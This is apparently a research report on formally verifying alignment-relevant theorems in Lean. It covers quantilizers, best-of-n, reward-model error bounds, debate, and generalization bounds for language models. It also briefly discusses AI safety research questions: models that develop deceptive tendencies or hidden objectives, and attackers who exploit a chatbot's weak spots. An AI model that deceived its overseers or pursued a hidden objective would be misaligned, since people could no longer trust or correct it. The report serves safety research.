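For infinitely many actions, one can use Mathlib's *Conditional Probability*, which defines the distribution conditional on a set S as the base distribution restricted to S and divided by S's probability. If that probability is at least q, the same bound follows. The statement has to name its base distribution explicitly. The Lean community's *Basic probability in Mathlib* describes a shortcut that gives a space a default probability measure, but warns that a lemma about the default measure doesn't automatically apply to others.

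If S has probability zero, Mathlib's conditional distribution defaults to zero everywhere, so its expected cost is also zero. An agent that always takes the single best of a continuum of actions would then appear perfectly safe, although it is the kind of agent Taylor was worried about. The hypothesis that q is positive excludes this case.

### Other short proofs

**The penalized optimum** is about as easy to check. For finitely many answers, the proof uses the identity J(p) = b log Z − b·KL(p‖p*) and the fact that the divergence is never negative. Mathlib's *Kullback-Leibler divergence* has a general version of that fact. DPO's formula then follows by taking logarithms.

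Lean evaluates both p(y)/0 and log 0 as 0. If the penalty were written literally as the sum Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p0(y)), the model could switch, without penalty, to answers that the starting model never gives, and the theorem would be false. Mathlib's own divergence is correctly infinite in this case. The simplest solution is to assume that p0(y) is positive for every answer.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a variant that limits the divergence to at most ε instead of penalizing it. It gives the same exponential formula for the optimum, with a multiplier λ > 0 in place of b. A formal proof would have to show that such a λ exists, and sometimes it doesn't. If the starting model gives the good answer 10% of the time, always giving the good answer has a divergence of log 10, about 2.3. This is the optimum whenever ε is at least log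 10, but the formula leaves the bad answer some probability for every positive λ. The theorem therefore needs an upper limit on ε. With infinitely many answers, it also needs a condition that keeps the normalizing constant finite, which heavy-tailed rewards can violate.

**Best-of-n sampling** makes no answer more than n times as likely as in a single draw, because it can return an answer only if at least one of the n samples equals it. The quantilizer proof then applies with n in place of 1/q, which gives a rough bound, though a sharper one exists. Under the rough bound, picking from 100 samples has the same cost bound as a 1% quantilizer, and its divergence is at most log 100, or about 4.6. The same argument covers any rule that picks one of the n samples, including soft best-of-n, which picks at random but favours high scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives divergence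 bounds for both best-of-n and soft best-of-n.

The sharper bound, log n − (n−1)/n, is 3.6 for n = 100. Proving it requires an integral and the fact that merging outcomes can't raise a divergence. That fact follows from Mathlib's *Chain rule for the Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which writes the divergence between two joint distributions as the divergence between their first components plus a nonnegative remainder. The first version of the rule in Mathlib avoids a measurability question about the remainder.

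The imitation bound ε·T(T+1)/2 comes from adding up T probabilities, and it could be stated with the kind of finite distributions Irving used for debate. The linear bound for DAgger also has a short proof if ε is given, but proving that DAgger reaches a small ε requires a regret bound for the learner.

The **weak-to-strong generalization** bound is easier to machine-check than its subject suggests, as long as the data are unlimited. Mathlib already has the geometric fact the proof needs, about the closest point in a convex set, as `norm_eq_iInf_iff_real_inner_le_zero`. The remaining step is to expand the squared distance from the supervisor's labels to the truth.

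### Theorems about finite data

The error bound for a linear reward model needs the newer learning theory libraries. Let Δ be the error in the fitted weights and Σ the average of xxᵀ over the feature differences x in the data. The root-mean-square error in score differences is then sqrt(ΔᵀΣΔ), written ‖Δ‖. A proof for a fixed set of comparisons goes as follows:

1. The fitted weights have at most the training loss of the true ones.
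2. If all scores are bounded, the Bradley–Terry loss curves upwards by at least some γ > 0 in every direction that the data cover. This gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ (2/γ)·G, where G is the length of the loss gradient at the true weights, measured with Σ⁻¹.
3. The gradient is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and the expected value of G is at most sqrt(k/(4n)) for k features.
4. McDiarmid's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − d, G exceeds its expected value by at most sqrt(k·log(1/d)/(2n)).

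StatsMLlib already contains McDiarmid's inequality, so most of the remaining work is linear algebra. But this approach gives a slightly weaker bound than the published one, with k·log(1/d) where Zhu and colleagues have k + log(1/d). For 10 features (k = 10) and 95% confidence (d = 0.05), these terms are about 30 and 13. The bound depends on their square root, so it is about 1.5 times as large, ignoring constants. Proving the published rate requires a finer inequality for the length of a random vector. The Gaussian tools of Zhang and colleagues don't directly supply it, because a recorded choice is yes or no and its noise isn't normally distributed.

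Step 2 also fails if the comparisons don't cover all k directions, because Σ then has no inverse. Mathlib defines the inverse as the zero matrix in this case, which would make G zero. The statement must either assume Σ is invertible or add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ.

A finite-sample version of the weak-to-strong bound has to control the squared differences over the whole class of functions at once, which is usually done with Rademacher complexity and a contraction inequality. The library from *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* has a contraction inequality only for finite classes. *FormalSLT* also lists one, so the first task would be to check whether it covers the class in question.

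The extension of quantilizers to tasks with many steps would be harder to check. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* replaces the fixed cutoff with a penalty in the reward and studies Markov decision processes with finitely many states. It shows that the best policy can depend on the current state alone and, under ordinary discounting, needn't change over time. Existing formalizations of value and policy iteration are a good basis for checking these claims. The paper's other main result, a polynomial-time algorithm, would also require a formal definition of running time.

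The same difficulty affects prover-estimator debate. Irving's Lean code counts questions to an oracle, but the newer prover-estimator theorem also limits the estimator's computation. To formalize it, someone would have to choose a model of computation and then define the protocol, stability and approximate equilibrium. Logical induction also needs a model of computation, for the traders that bet on mathematical statements, and its paper is more than a hundred pages long. The market prices at each step come from a fixed-point theorem closely related to the existence of Nash equilibria, which *GameTheory (Lean 4)* already proves.

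### Theories that still have to be built

Singular learning theory studies models in which many parameter settings produce the same function, as happens in neural networks. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ. The volume of parameter settings with excess loss below ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ. With k parameters that all matter separately, λ is k/2. If a model multiplies its input by a·b and the right output is always 0, it has two parameters, but λ is 1/2 instead of 1 because the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero. AISI mentions learning coefficients as one way to detect distinct phases of training.

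This two-parameter example is a calculus exercise that Lean could check now. The general theorem uses resolution of singularities, a deep result in algebraic geometry that turns a complicated loss function into simple products by a change of variables. Lean covered little algebraic geometry until recently. In December 2025, *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* reported that even divisors and intersection numbers seemed to be missing. The Stacks Project, which now has a Lean formalization, proves resolution only for surfaces.

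A theory that hasn't been formalized is a smaller obstacle than it was a year ago, if someone has written it down. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) builds the theory of Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing a curved space, by following a 2007 monograph by Morgan and Tian. Singular learning theory also has monographs that a formalization could follow.

The simplest objects in infra-Bayesianism are sets of probability distributions with worst-case expected values, which Mathlib can express. *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets and infra* has proofs that seem suitable for formalization. One is about policies that agree for more and more steps before they diverge. If two policies agree for the first T steps, they give the same distribution over those steps. Histories that agree for that long are at most γ^T apart, so the expected values of any 1-Lipschitz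 function under the two policies differ by at most γ^T, which shrinks to zero as T grows because γ is below 1. Mathlib has the infinite trajectories and the notions of convergence that this argument uses.

Other parts of the theory don't have settled definitions. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* tries several mathematical settings for interpreting the logic's statements, partly to repair maps that fail to be continuous, and reports that none of them works. An AI system could formalize any of these attempts, but the result would probably be obsolete once somebody found a setting that works.

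Both the library and the theorem are missing for the training of deep networks. AISI describes a significant gap between typical training setups and theoretical models of them. Its open questions include whether the noise from small batches is essential or merely convenient, and why normalization layers work so well. People could formalize the existing written proofs for simplified networks, such as infinitely wide ones, but those proofs wouldn't cover the networks that companies train.

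### Questions without a theorem

Many people most want a guarantee that training doesn't produce a deceptive model, but there is no such theorem to check. AISI asks how likely language models are to develop deceptive tendencies, and whether researchers can define a measurable statistic that correlates with a hidden objective different from the training objective. AISI says it knows of no prior work on the second question. A theorem would need definitions of "objective" and "hidden" that apply to a network's parameters, and a description of training precise enough to reason about.

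Some other questions on AISI's list are closer to becoming theorems. One is whether an overseer that declines to judge unsafe questions can still guarantee bounded regret. Another is how to bound the harm a system's mistakes can cause, given limits on an adversary's power. Researchers could write a candidate statement for either in Lean before anyone knows a proof, as the Manifund applicant proposes to do with conjectures.

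### Estimating the price

Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a week of work. At $50 an hour, that is $2,000 a page. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long and concludes that formalizing OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations would have taken 132,800 hours. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours.

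Recent projects suggest a price of $4 to $200 a page. The combinatorics textbook cost about $200 a page, and the 20 optimization papers cost between $4 and $120 a page, depending on how one counts discounted tokens. The Next Web calculates that the Fermat proof would have cost $300,000 at list prices for the tokens Claude wrote, and says the proof covered thousands of pages of literature. If the total was 2,000 pages, that is $150 a page. Buzzard's project to formalize the theorem by hand had £1 million for five years.

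These fees leave out most of the human work, which depends more on the definitions than on the number of pages. *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* gives a low estimate. Its author had never used Lean, but formalized and documented a purely combinatorial theorem in about a day, with Claude Code writing every line. The geometric half of the argument was not formalized. At the other end, *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem* (Freer, 2026) reports just under three months of work for about 43,500 lines, with extensive help from AI models. For a single new result in learning theory, the formalization of about 4,500 lines in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* is a useful guide to size.

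The estimates below combine these figures. Fees are $4 to $200 a page, rounded, and human time covers writing the statements, supervising the AI system and reviewing the result. Page counts for the longer results are rough guesses.

| Guarantee | Definitions available? | Theorems in a library? | Written proof | Estimated human time | Estimated AI fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer cost bound | Yes | Yes | Half a page | Up to 1 day | $2–$100 |
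| Penalized optimum, best-of-n, imitation, weak-to-strong with unlimited data | Yes | Yes | 1–2 pages each | 1–5 days each | $4–$400 each |
| Linear reward-model error, weak-to-strong with finite data | Yes | Mostly | 5–15 pages each | 1–4 weeks each | $20–$3,000 each |
| Quantilizers for multi-step tasks | Yes, except running time | Partly | 10–20 pages | 2–6 weeks | $40–$4,000 |
| Prover-estimator debate | Partly | Partly | 30–60 pages | 1–3 months | $120–$12,000 |
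| Logical induction | Partly | Partly | Over 100 pages | 1–4 months | $500–$26,000 |
| Singular learning theory | Partly | No | 500–1,500 pages with prerequisites | 3–12 months | $2,000–$300,000 |
| Infra-Bayesian theory | Only the basic parts | Partly | Scattered, some unfinished | No estimate for the whole | No estimate |
| Training of realistic deep networks | Partly | No | None | No estimate | No estimate |
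| Whether training produces deception | No | No | None | No estimate | No estimate |

The fee ranges are wide because they come from projects that used different models and wasted different amounts of work. The low end may be more realistic for new projects. Anthropic reports that agents on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

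All these estimates assume a correct written proof exists. Lorell's month of work on natural latents included finding the proof, and nobody could have predicted how long that would take. Improving the theorem afterwards went faster. According to comments on *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, contributors lowered the theorem's constant from 96 to below 7, again with a Lean proof.

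By these estimates, the minimum Manifund budget is enough for the quantilizer bound and the four other short results, which together would take a little over four weeks at most. The remaining four weeks or so might be enough for the reward-model bound. The six-month budget could add prover-estimator debate or logical induction, but at the high end, the fees for either would far exceed the $500 a month the applicant set aside for AI and servers. The hand-written statements would save readers the most effort on these longer results. The quantilizer's statement is about as long as its proof, so a reader could check both.

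## What would a checked theorem say about a real AI system?

A theorem that Lean has checked guarantees something about a real reward model or chatbot only if the system meets all the theorem's hypotheses. Real systems rarely do, and even a small violation can make the guarantee worthless.

### Where the hypotheses fail

Independence fails when a few people supply many of the labels. Suppose 20 labellers judge 500 answer pairs each, and the reward model's errors on two pairs from the same labeller have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the measured error rate is 26 times what it would be if the pairs were independent, so the 10,000 pairs are equivalent to about 385 independent ones. As a rough guide, Hoeffding's inequality with n = 385 gives a margin of 7 percentage points for a single fixed rule, instead of 1.4.

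The distribution of questions changes once people start using the system. Suppose a chatbot answers 0.1% of questions wrongly in training conditions, and all its errors fall on one kind of request that makes up 0.1% of the training questions. If users discover the weakness and make only that kind of request, every answer will be wrong. Under the argument behind the quantilizer bound, an error rate of 0.1% can rise to 100% in this way if deployment can make some inputs 1,000 times as likely. A factor of 1,000 isn't extreme for text, because a 700-token prompt becomes more than 1,000 times as likely if each token is just 1% more likely in deployment than in training.

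Theorems about recovering a reward from comparisons assume that some reward function in the class explains people's choices. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no assignment of rewards fits. If every pair appears equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for each pair, which is off by about 17 percentage points however much data there is. Ordinary generalization bounds hold without this assumption, but they only limit the gap between the error rates on old and new comparisons and don't show that there is a true reward to recover.

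Generalization bounds also apply to whatever rule training returns, because developers can measure its empirical risk. Theorems about debate apply only if training gets close to an equilibrium. AISI asks whether learning theory could detect when a model has reached only a local minimum. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, with ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest prover's guaranteed average reward is only 1/4,096, so training would have to respond to tiny differences in reward.

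Many bounds require the loss to lie in a known interval, as an error rate always does. The usual training loss of a language model is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The standard remedy is prediction smoothing, which mixes a share α of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss can't exceed about 13 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). But the theorem then covers a model that picks one token in ten at random. Smoothing also can't limit the harm from a real accident.

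Most of these theorems limit the average error rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, a system that makes a million decisions a day gets about 1,000 of them wrong, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones. An attacker who makes 5,000 attempts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. For high-stakes uses, AISI asks whether something like online training could test candidate actions before the system carries one out, and whether developers could restrict what a system can do when it fails.

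### Why bounds for large networks are often vacuous

A bound is vacuous if random guessing would already meet it. Uniform bounds, which cover every rule in the hypothesis class at once, tend to be vacuous for large networks. A very large class may contain a network that gets every training comparison right and all others wrong. Its generalization gap is 100%, so a uniform bound for that class must be at least 100%, even if training would never produce this network.

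Compression bounds avoid this by giving simpler networks a better guarantee. Before seeing the data, one chooses a code that describes each network as a string of bits, with no string being the start of another. A network with a code of L bits receives a share 2^(−L) of the allowed failure probability d. For losses between 0 and 1, the union bound then gives, with probability at least 1 − d and for all networks at once,

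```
population risk − empirical risk  ≤  sqrt( (L·log 2 + log(1/d)) / (2n) )
```

The right-hand side is below 1 only if the code takes less than about 2.9 bits per data point. With a million comparisons, a reward model would have to fit in about 360 kilobytes.

Language models have far more training data. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for them by treating each document as one data point. The models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treated each token as a data point instead, and used a martingale inequality because tokens in a document aren't independent.

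With 2 bits per parameter and 1.2 trillion tokens, LLaMA2-7B provably predicts the wrong next token at most 47.5% of the time. The limit for LLaMA2-70B is higher, at 58.3%, even though the larger model fits the data better, because the formula adds more to the measured error when a model has more parameters. It adds about 6 percentage points for 7 billion parameters and about 20 for 70 billion.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) reduced the complexity term with an inequality that accounts for the variance of the loss. In a typical example with 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token, so the model's typical probability for the correct token could be as low as about a sixth of what it was in training. Their formula sets the smoothing share α to 0.1 in that example,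 so this guarantee too is for a model that picks one token in ten at random.

The strongest recent results come from a better way to encode a model. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model side by side. The teacher learns from real text, while the student learns only from samples of its own text that the teacher selects. Anyone with the starting model and a record of these selections could rebuild the student exactly, so the record is a code for the student. The record is short because each selection takes few bits to record when the teacher and student make similar predictions.

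For a student with 247 million parameters that predicts text one character at a time, the bound on the gap is 0.26 nats per character. A typical English token has about four characters, so this is roughly 1 nat per token. Qiu and colleagues report that their bounds for models with up to a billion parameters improve with scale. They estimate the code's length without producing the code, because encoding time grows exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student. They show the estimation error is probably below 1%. The bound applies to the student, not to the teacher that learned from real text.

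A non-vacuous bound can still be very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives GPT-2 Small a bound of 14.84 bits per token, against 15.62 for random guessing. That guarantees the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 29,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a random guess. With less calibration data, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

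| Source | Model | Guarantee | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per parameter | At most 47.5% wrong next tokens | 99.99% wrong |
| Lotfi and colleagues | LLaMA2-70B at 2 bits per parameter | At most 58.3% wrong next tokens | 99.99% wrong |
| Finzi and colleagues | Typical model with 20 tokens per parameter | Loss at most 1.8 nats per token above the training loss of about 2 | Loss of 11 nats |
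| Qiu and colleagues | 247-million-parameter student | Loss at most 0.26 nats per character above the training loss | Loss of 4.6 nats |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | Gemma-2B | Loss at most 13.60 bits per token | Loss of 17.97 bits |

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such bounds for language models cover compressed versions of the models, not the originals. The token-level theorems also don't cover new contexts, because they keep the data set's contexts fixed and treat only the next token as random. None of these results limits how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer, since an accurate prediction of harmful text counts as a success. Lotfi and colleagues found weaker guarantees for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the base models, because training for dialogue makes a model worse at predicting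 ordinary text.

Another approach measures how much the trained model depends on any single example. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses a program that tracks a range for every parameter during training. The ranges contain every network that training could produce if someone replaced up to k examples. The paper uses these ranges to calculate how much the loss could change, and then to bound the expected gap. At the default setting, correcting for the randomness of the sample at 95% confidence multiplies this bound by about 3.9.

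For classifiers trained on top of language models such as Gemma-4-E2B, the bounds are much tighter than those from earlier rigorous methods. A simple reward model could have the same structure. But the ranges widen with network depth and training time, which can make the bounds vacuous. The guarantee also concerns the average gap over all possible training samples, while a developer has only one trained network.

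### Certifying one trained network

Bagnall and Stewart's 2019 Coq system, MLCert, connects a checked theorem to runnable software. In Coq, users define a learning procedure and prove a generalization bound for it, then extract executable code from the definition. MLCert also works with TensorFlow, a standard machine learning library. Bagnall and Stewart used MLCert to prove bounds for neural networks trained on Extended MNIST, a data set of handwritten characters.

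MLCert can bound the true error using either the training error or the error on a separate test set, and the test-set bound can be much tighter. Suppose a network has 8,000 weights of 2 bits each and trains on 240,000 images. The union bound over all possible weights allows a gap of 15 percentage points between training error and true error. If developers instead test the finished network on 40,000 new images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.6 points with 95% confidence, however many weights the network has. The same is true for a language model. Compression bounds help explain why large networks generalize, but a developer who only needs an error rate should use new test data. The test-set bound holds only if those data resemble the data in deployment and nobody used them to choose the model.

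If the input distribution is known exactly, a proof can avoid sampling. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had a single layer and was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

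Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers. Gross and colleagues found that these models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. They used this account to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all 17 million possible inputs:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Cost if the range of numbers doubles |
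|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | 32 times |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% | 8 times |
| Also group small numbers and assume the worst about each part | about 2 million | 70.2% | 4 times |

The middle row relies on the fact that if a model with this architecture is right on certain simpler inputs, it is also right on the inputs that mix them. The last row takes less computation because it handles the parts of the calculation separately, but its bound is weaker because the worst cases for different parts may never occur together. A program calculates the bound for each trained model, and a written proof shows that the program's output is always a valid lower bound.

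Lengthening the list from four numbers to five makes the brute-force proof about 80 times as long, but the middle proof only about 1.6 times as long. Running a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 on every possible 1,000-token prompt would take more than 10^4,700 steps, so any proof about such a model has to rely on an explanation of how it works.

Such explanations are never exact, and their worst-case errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't add up in a real network. If so, better interpretability research alone may not make these proofs practical for large models.

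Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that combine rearrangements of a few objects, and finds that a more complete explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof. With five objects there are only 14,400 possible inputs, so checking them all is easy. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to build proofs from crosscoders, which describe a network's internal activity using learned features. These descriptions become less accurate in deeper layers. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, extract a smaller circuit from a network and prove that the two agree throughout a continuous region of inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside that region.

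### The objection that proofs create false confidence

"Honest" and "harmless" have no exact definition, unlike "the largest of four numbers". Quinn Dougherty, who had worked with proof assistants for four years, considers this one of several reasons not to base an alignment strategy on formal proofs. In *speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment*, Dougherty argues that the gap between a specification and the world does more damage than errors in the software. A proof removes only the errors in the software, and may leave people feeling safer than they are. Dougherty adds that people can't express what they care about, such as the absence of deception, in any specification language with good tools.

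The other two arguments are weaker now than when Dougherty made them. One is that proofs are slow and expensive, so companies that insist on them lose to companies that focus on users. AI systems have since made proofs much cheaper. The other is that nobody has to believe a proof they don't understand. Dougherty imagines an alien sending a one-gigabyte Coq file that supposedly proves the Riemann hypothesis, and advises against trusting it just because it compiles. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified a very long Lean proof of that hypothesis in November 2026, but only after confirming that it proved the right statement and running several checkers. Those checks address both of the dangers that Dougherty calls more likely in the comments, which are bugs in the proof assistant and mistakes in the formalization.

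A proof about a mathematical model of an AI system still doesn't prove the same thing about the system itself, and readers could easily misread some certificates. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes a "certificate of generalization", which proves that a model's developer correctly calculated a number that tends to be low for models that generalize well. The paper states that this doesn't prove a link between the number and the true generalization gap, but someone who sees only the certificate could easily assume that it does.

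A commenter on Dougherty's post who works on software for self-driving cars would use proofs for the ordinary code around a neural network. Engineers can prove that a module doesn't leak memory, or that an optimized version gives the same outputs as the original. The commenter would measure the network's reliability by testing, and shut the machine down when it leaves the conditions in which the tests went well. Dougherty liked this plan, which gives up on proving that the network itself behaves well.

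### Can developers test the assumptions one by one?

Another commenter on the post asks whether it would help to formalize current alignment proposals and their implicit assumptions. Dougherty replies that formal methods "do not second guess assumptions", and that most work in such a young field happens before anyone has stated the assumptions. The commenter agrees that formal guarantees of real-world alignment are largely unattainable because the assumptions don't match the real world, but still sees a use for formalization. Researchers could make a table with a row for each alignment method and a column for each assumption that its proof needs, then compare methods by how realistic their assumptions are. They would make progress by replacing broad assumptions with better supported ones.

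For the hypotheses discussed above, such a list might look like this:

| Assumption | Possible test | Weaker assumption or different guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Labels are independent | Compare errors within and between labellers | Treat each labeller, not each comparison, as one data point |
| The class contains the true reward | Look for cycles in people's preferences | Compare with the best reward function in the class |
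| Training reached an equilibrium | Train new opponents against the finished model | Include in the bound the largest gain that an opponent could make |
| The loss is bounded | None needed for error rates | Smooth the predictions |
| Deployment resembles training | Compare user questions with training questions | Keep training during deployment and bound the regret |
| A low average error is enough | Search for harmful failures | Limit the damage that one decision can do |

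The commenter is right about the first two rows. Their tests are easy to run, and the replacements are ordinary theorems that someone could check in Lean. The test for equilibrium is weaker because it can find a better strategy but can't show that none exists.

The assumption about deployment matters most for safety, but it is also the one that testing helps with least. To guarantee an error rate of at most 0.1% when deployment can make some inputs 1,000 times as likely, developers need an error rate of one in a million in training conditions. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about three million independent test questions with no errors. Even then, the factor of 1,000 is a guess about future users, some of whom will be looking for the model's weaknesses. Data from past use can show that the guess was too low, but not that it will remain high enough.

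A list of a theorem's named hypotheses can also be incomplete. For the finite-class bound in Lean, the list would omit the independence assumption and the choice of what counts as an error, which is part of the loss function. Lean can't check whether that loss function measures the harm that people want to prevent.

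## Would machine-checking change how alignment research is done?

How much alignment theorists would gain from machine-checking depends partly on how often their written proofs are wrong. Most of the evidence on error rates comes from neighbouring fields.

### Errors in written proofs

Zhang lists three cases from reinforcement learning. Two came up earlier: the 2012 paper by Degris and colleagues, which has an erratum, and Borkar's textbook, which had a gap in its first version. In the third, Wan and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an earlier peer-reviewed paper had given only a "pseudoproof" of their own main result. Zhang adds that experts know of other gaps that nobody has documented.

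The best-known flawed proof in machine learning concerns Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks. The 2015 paper that introduced Adam included a proof that it converges on convex problems. In 2018, Reddi, Kale and Kumar found an error in the proof and gave a one-parameter problem on which Adam converges to the worst possible answer. Suppose x must lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is 3x on every third step and −x on the others. Over three steps the losses add up to x, so the best choice is −1. But Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of how large recent gradients were. If that estimate depends mostly on the latest gradients, a gradient of 3 moves x about as far as a gradient of −1 does. Two of every three steps move x toward 1, so it ends up there.

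Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, a variant of Adam with its own convergence proof. A year later, Tran and Phong found a mistake in that proof too, and repaired it. Developers kept using Adam throughout, because it worked well in practice and they had never relied on its proof. They can't fall back on practical experience in this way when a safety argument is about behaviour that nobody can test.

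The largest systematic count of mistakes is in *To Err Is Human* (2025), by Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues. They ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from two leading machine learning conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in mathematics or formulas. At NeurIPS, one of the conferences, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

People reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. To estimate how many mistakes the checker misses, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 in their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates hold for all the papers, the true average is about 6.5 mistakes per paper.

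Most of these mistakes are minor, and the mathematical ones include typos in equations. About 27% of the papers had at least one flagged mistake that might affect their results or mislead a reader, but that category also covers errors outside proofs, such as a data set described as 100 times its real size. One of the flagged mistakes was in the proof of a theorem that a certain network gives different graphs different representations. The proof assumed that two graphs with the same pooled output have the same end nodes, but pooling discards which node each value came from. The study doesn't report how many papers contain a false theorem.

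Pure mathematics gives a more direct figure. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the field's most selective journals. In seven of them, the main theorem was false as written because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and any expert would have supplied them without noticing.

Nobody has made a similar count for alignment theory. Its known errors include a wrong constant in a lemma about RLHF, a definition that broke the main theorem of a debate preprint, and the fatal flaw in the natural latents proof. The first two were easy to repair, but finding another proof about natural latents took most of a year.

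### Can AI reviewers find the errors without Lean?

An AI model can also review an ordinary written proof without anyone formalizing it first. Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* describes a trial at STOC 2026, a leading theory conference. Authors could submit a draft before the deadline and get comments within 24 hours. The tool found errors in calculation and logic. ICML, a large machine learning conference, ran a similar programme in 2026 and says the feedback let authors fix theoretical gaps before peer review.

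AI verifiers still miss many errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested them on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with eight attempts per paper, two verifiers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones.

A more careful reviewer can find errors that other reviews miss. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify also found a major error in a proof about two ways of constructing a basis in representation theory, which GPT-6 Pro had drafted and another AI system had reviewed. After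 GPT-6 Pro corrected that error, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found a second error that again invalidated the proof.

An author who gets a clean report from such a reviewer can't tell whether the proof is correct or the reviewer missed something. Formalization can help. Several independent AI reviews had passed the arguments in *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), but when its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize the paper in Lean, by the second day the model had found gaps in two cases of the proof, which it repaired. It finished after eight days of continuous work, but a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on hypotheses that nobody had derived, and removing them took further work.

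Formalization also introduces errors. When Zhang and colleagues ran LeanMarathon on a paper about a problem of Erdős and Graham, its plan needed 16 repairs, most of them to correct mistakes the agents had made in translating the paper. But the run also exposed a gap in the published proof, at the central step of the general theorem.

An informal AI review before submission is a sensible minimum for most papers. Formalization is worth the extra work for theorems that other results or a safety case will depend on.

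### A theory paper with Lean certificates

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on neural network training, used Lean in this way. Gradient descent usually trains networks well, but it can't learn some functions in a reasonable time even though a network can represent them. A standard example is parity, which is whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. One possible explanation is that training on such functions gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

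The paper studies tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network arranged as a tree. Each node combines its inputs by multiplication, using trainable weights, and passes the result towards the root. The simplest case is a chain of two weights, a and b, with output ab. If the correct output is 1, the loss is

```
½ (ab − 1)²
```

The loss has zero slope wherever ab = 1, where the fit is perfect, and also at a = b = 0. The point at zero is a saddle, not a minimum, because raising both weights together lowers the loss.

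Furman and colleagues prove two main theorems for any target that the network can represent:

- Every local minimum is a perfect fit if its weights have the smallest sum of squares that gives the same output. In the example, a = b = 1 meets this condition, but a = 2 and b = ½ does not.
- At every other point with zero slope, some part of the network uses less than its full capacity, as at a = b = 0.

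These theorems suggest that difficult targets are slow to learn because of very flat saddles rather than bad local minima. For the parity of all n input bits, the paper describes a half-trained network where moving the weights a small distance s lowers the loss by at most a constant times s^(n/2+1). With 16 bits and s = 0.1, this upper bound is the constant times one billionth.

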